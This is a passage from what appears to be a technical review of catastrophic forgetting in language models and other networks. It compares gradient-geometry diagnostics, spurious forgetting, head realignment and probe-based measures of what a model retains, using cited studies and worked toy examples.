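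But TFGN also learned much less. Training on Python reduced its Python perplexity from 18.1 to 10.8, while standard fine-tuning reduced it from 18.4 to 2.8. Measured by loss, TFGN improved only about 27% as much. Ganguli attributes this to training first on ordinary prose and then freezing most of the model, which left only about 14% of the weights trainable. Freezing could explain some of the protection against forgetting, so a fair test would freeze a comparable share of an ordinary model and train both to the same Python loss.

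Across the five TFGN models, more orthogonal gradients also didn't consistently go with less forgetting. The version added to a pretrained LLaMA 3.1 8B had the least forgetting, with backward transfer of −0.007, but the second-highest gradient cosine. It learned only three kinds of text, so it is less directly comparable to the others.

TFGN has no separate orthogonality penalty that researchers could switch off, and Ganguli describes the near-orthogonal gradients as a result of the design. The study therefore shows that low forgetting and low gradient cosines occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Each result comes from a single seed, and Ganguli releases the mechanism and code only under a non-disclosure agreement.

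### The controls a causal test needs

A fair test would compare models at the same new-task score and update norm, and would include a control that projects random directions out of the updates. If the control protects old tasks equally well, the benefit doesn't come from the choice of directions.

A control that removes random directions must remove as much of the update as the real method does, so matching the number of directions is not enough. If the old task's 64 main directions account for 10% of the update's squared length and 64 random directions account for only 1.6%, the control's update must be shrunk further to match.

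| Study | Equal new-task learning | Equal update size | Comparison without the geometric step | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steele, O-LoRA | Not reported | Not reported | Ordinary LoRA | No |
| Pasquali and colleagues, Slice | Roughly, against LoRA-GA | Only at the start | LoRA-GA | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, FOGO | Doubtful on PACS | Fixed step length, not total distance | Muon, in part | No |
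| Wang and colleagues, merging | Same updates before merging | Not controlled | Gate removed | No |
| Ganguli, TFGN | No | Not reported | No | No |

None of these experiments has all the controls. FOGO uses random projection only to compress its stored directions, which doesn't serve as a control. A
control would replace those directions with random ones. Ding and colleagues came closer by comparing the effects of restoring selected neurons and random ones, but their test repaired damage instead of preventing it.

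### Why forecasts and interventions can disagree

A method can work even if its diagnostic is a poor predictor of forgetting. For example, pairwise geometry conflict had almost no correlation with the immediate damage to old subjects, yet the merging method that uses it performed well. Other parts of the method may explain most of its performance. But a diagnostic with many false alarms can also be useful if protection has little downside. Suppose damage comes from 10 of a model's 100 layers, and a diagnostic flags 50 layers, including those 10. Protecting all 50 prevents the damage, even though 80% of them didn't need protection.

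Methods that measure conflict at every step also have more information than a forecast made at the start. Nguyen and colleagues show why this matters in an image classifier trained with few examples of five of its classes. The cosine between the rare and common classes' gradients stayed near −0.1 throughout. Training raised the loss on the rare classes for about the first 200 steps, and on the common classes after that. The cosine indicated a conflict but not which classes' loss would rise, because that also depended on the size of each gradient.

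Conversely, a measure can predict forgetting well but give no useful way to prevent it. Suppose the old task's loss is 50x², and three runs of increasing length, each starting at x = 0, produce (x, y) updates of (0.1, 1), (0.2, 2) and (0.3, 3). The old loss rises by 0.5, 2 and 4.5, so ranking the runs by update norm also ranks them by forgetting. But nearly all of each update is along y, which doesn't affect the old loss. Removing the y component would shorten every update by about 90% without preventing any forgetting.

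## Forgetting that a small repair reverses

A model that stops answering an old question correctly may have lost the information, or it may still hold the information in its internal features but no longer turn it into the right answer. A drop in score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so how well a geometric measure predicts forgetting can depend on which kind of forgetting researchers compare it with.

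### Facts that survive a collapse in accuracy

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They taught it to answer questions about those people (Task 0), then about 20,000 new people (Task 1). Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of 62,500 steps on Task 1.

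To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned saved copies of the model on half of the Task 0 questions and tested them on the other half. The two halves share no facts, so this repair couldn't teach the model the answers it was tested on. After the repair, accuracy on the untrained half was near 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final model. They call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model loses "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

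The repair was not especially small here. One pass through half of the questions takes at least 3,000 steps at the fine-tuning batch size, about 20 times as many as it took to cause the damage. In another of their experiments, only ten examples were enough to restore a chat model's refusals.

The first 150 steps on Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as Task 0 training had, and the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions. Later steps moved the weights in nearly orthogonal directions, mainly in the layers closest to the input. Subspace overlap and gradient conflict would therefore have correctly predicted that the model's answers would get worse, but wrongly predicted that it would lose the facts.

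Zheng and colleagues' theory instead attributes spurious forgetting to orthogonal updates. If W is a layer's weight matrix and the update ΔW satisfies WᵀΔW = 0, the change in the layer's outputs is orthogonal to all of its old outputs. For example, if the old outputs all lie along the first axis, the update can't change their positions on that axis. This helps explain how the facts could survive, but not why accuracy collapsed, because a later layer that used only the first axis would produce the same output as before. The collapse also happened during the early steps, which weren't orthogonal to the Task 0 update. And the theory's condition compares an update with the existing weights, whereas the measured angles compare two updates.

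Their remedy is to freeze the input embeddings and the layers closest to the input.

| Method | Task 0 accuracy | Task 1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection, all layers | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection, attention layers | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Freezing 8 layers | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Freezing 7 layers, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

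Freezing worked without preventing the model from learning Task 1, since accuracy on that task was the same. But even 44.2% is less than half the accuracy that the repair recovered. Gradient projection failed, probably because it removed only one average direction of early damage. Across ten repeated runs, the directions of that damage had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4.

### A shared shift and a slower drift

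Removing a direction from the update worked better after training had finished. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts until its recall of old ones collapsed. They then subtracted the strongest singular direction from each weight matrix's update, which restored most of the old facts. Subtracting a random rank-1 matrix of the same size had no effect. The projection experiments in the previous section lacked this kind of control. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one.

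Palit and colleagues explain this with two processes. Learning the new facts first shifts the model's internal states for all the old facts in a common direction, which favours the new answers but preserves the differences between old facts. A slower drift then changes each old fact separately and erodes it. Further training on the new facts alone reversed much of the shift when those facts concerned invented people, but not when they concerned real products, possibly because the type of product is a clue to its manufacturer and so the shift remained useful. They tested only one pretrained model.

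The two processes may need different predictors. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped generating sequences with the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps their internal features continued to represent deleted and retained versions of the same symbol as equivalent.

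The outputs changed after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the features changed after a time proportional to 1/η². This would be expected if the outputs change through steps in a consistent direction, which cover a distance of ηN after N steps, and the features change through random steps, which typically cover only η√N. In this setting, the size of the first gradient signal helped predict how soon the outputs would change. The loss of features depended on accumulated noise, which a gradient taken at the start doesn't measure.

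### Three ways to measure retention

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of forgetting in three ways. They trained models on sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks, then had them choose among the labels from every task. The first measurement uses the trained head, the output layer trained with the rest of the model. The second uses a probe, a new linear classifier trained on the model's frozen features. The third uses no trained classifier and measures separability, or how well the features group examples by label.

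After plain sequential fine-tuning, text-generating models had an average backward transfer of −86.7 points, measured through the trained head. Models that classify text, such as BERT, also showed severe forgetting through the head, but their backward transfer was close to zero when measured with the probe. The separability result was between the head and probe results.

However, there may have been little gain to lose. Training on a new task raised the probe's score by less than 5 points on average, so even before that training, the features contained most of the information the probe uses.

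The table shows backward transfer for four of the 27 additional runs that Kim and colleagues report. Clustering sorts the features into groups and then matches the groups to labels. Nearest class mean assigns each example to the label whose average features are closest to its own. CLSER replays old examples and keeps slowly updated copies of the model.

| Run | Trained head | Clustering | Nearest class mean |
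|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TACRED, plain fine-tuning | −72.1 | −14.6 | −6.0 |
| Llama, TACRED, CLSER | −80.7 | +3.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama, Banking77, LoRA | −86.1 | −1.9 | −3.9 |
| Qwen, CLINC150, CLSER | −94.0 | −22.5 | −36.4 |

On TACRED, CLSER forgot more than plain fine-tuning when measured through the head, but less on both feature measures, clustering and nearest class mean. Across all 27 runs, backward transfer through the head has a rank correlation of 0.47 with the clustering measure and 0.73 with nearest class mean. Among the 18 Llama runs, the correlations are 0.32 and 0.57. A diagnostic that perfectly ranked the 27 runs by forgetting measured through the head would therefore have a rank correlation of only 0.47 with forgetting measured by clustering.

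### Realigning only the output head

Kim and colleagues next retrained only the output head on each old task just before testing that task. This raised average accuracy after plain fine-tuning from 11.1% to 74.7%, closing about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all tasks together, which scored 96.4%. With L2KD, which replays generated examples and learns from a teacher model, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 95.6%.

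These figures are optimistic because the head was trained again on the old task's full training data. They can also reflect knowledge in the features that didn't come from that task. With plain fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B, training on a TACRED task raised the realigned head's score by 22 points, and later training lowered it by 1 point. On CLINC150, the score rose by 93 points and later fell by 23. The CLINC150 result is therefore much better evidence that the model retained what it had learned during the sequence.

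Head repair doesn't always work. On FewRel, a plain fine-tuned model was still about 44 points below joint training after realignment. Masip and colleagues rebuilt the output heads of an image model trained on five tasks and recovered accuracy on the first task but little on the others. They attribute most of the remaining loss to features that had faded. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) restored most, but not all, of an old task's probe accuracy with a linear transformation of the features, which also supports a mixed account.

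### How the target changes a diagnostic's accuracy

Suppose a model computes an internal feature h = ax + b, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The input x is 2 when the right answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", and the two cases are equally common. The head outputs "yes" if h is above zero. With a = 1 and b = 0, it is right 97.7% of the time.

Suppose an update changes a by −0.1 and b by 3. Most "no" examples now have features above zero, so the head's accuracy falls to 55.8%. But the two groups are still almost as far apart as before, so a probe that moves the threshold from 0 to 3 classifies 96.4% of examples correctly. Accuracy has dropped by 42.0 points with the head and 1.3 points with the probe.

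| Change in a | Change in b | Update norm | Points lost, trained head | Points lost, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 | 1.02 | 11.7 | 3.2 |
| −0.4 | 2 | 2.04 | 37.2 | 9.2 |
| −0.1 | 3 | 3.00 | 42.0 | 1.3 |
| −0.3 | 4 | 4.01 | 47.5 | 5.8 |

Across these four updates, the norm has a rank correlation of 1 with the head's forgetting and 0 with the probe's. For the size of the change in a, the correlations are 0 and 1, respectively. Neither measure is better in general, and a researcher who tested only one target would reject a diagnostic that correctly ranks the updates by forgetting on the other.

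Real networks can show a similar gap. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), an image classifier's accuracy on its first task fell to zero after later training, while probe accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%.

### Which target suits which use

A reasonable objection is that users only interact with the deployed model. If it gives wrong answers to medical questions, a probe that could find the right ones in its features doesn't help them. Kim and colleagues themselves warn against mistaking recoverable performance for deployed performance.

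Their more realistic repair supports the objection. Realigning the head with about one stored example per class raised average accuracy across four runs only from 35.9% to 59.7%. Measured forgetting improved more, from −69.7 to −17.1 points, partly because the realigned head also scored lower immediately after each task.

Deployed accuracy is therefore the right target when deciding whether to release a model, and a failure counts until someone repairs it. But other decisions depend on what a repair could recover.

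| Decision | Suitable target |
|---|---|
| Release the model as it is | Deployed score on old tasks |
| Keep a damaged model or return to an earlier one | Score after a repair the developer can afford |
| Repair the head or retrain the whole model | Loss that remains after realigning the head |
| Accept that deliberate unlearning has worked | Probe accuracy and performance after brief retraining |

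When developers try to remove knowledge on purpose, known as unlearning, the knowledge may remain even when the deployed score is low. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that some methods reduced an image classifier's accuracy on the unwanted class to zero, but a probe could still identify that class well.

The choice of target also affects how to read Wang and colleagues' correlations, because they compared their geometric measures only with deployed scores. Brief retraining restored most of the mathematics score that Ding and colleagues' model had lost, and a similar repair could show how much of each subject's loss was recoverable here. Pairwise measures of overlap between subjects might still predict the smaller loss that remained after the repair.
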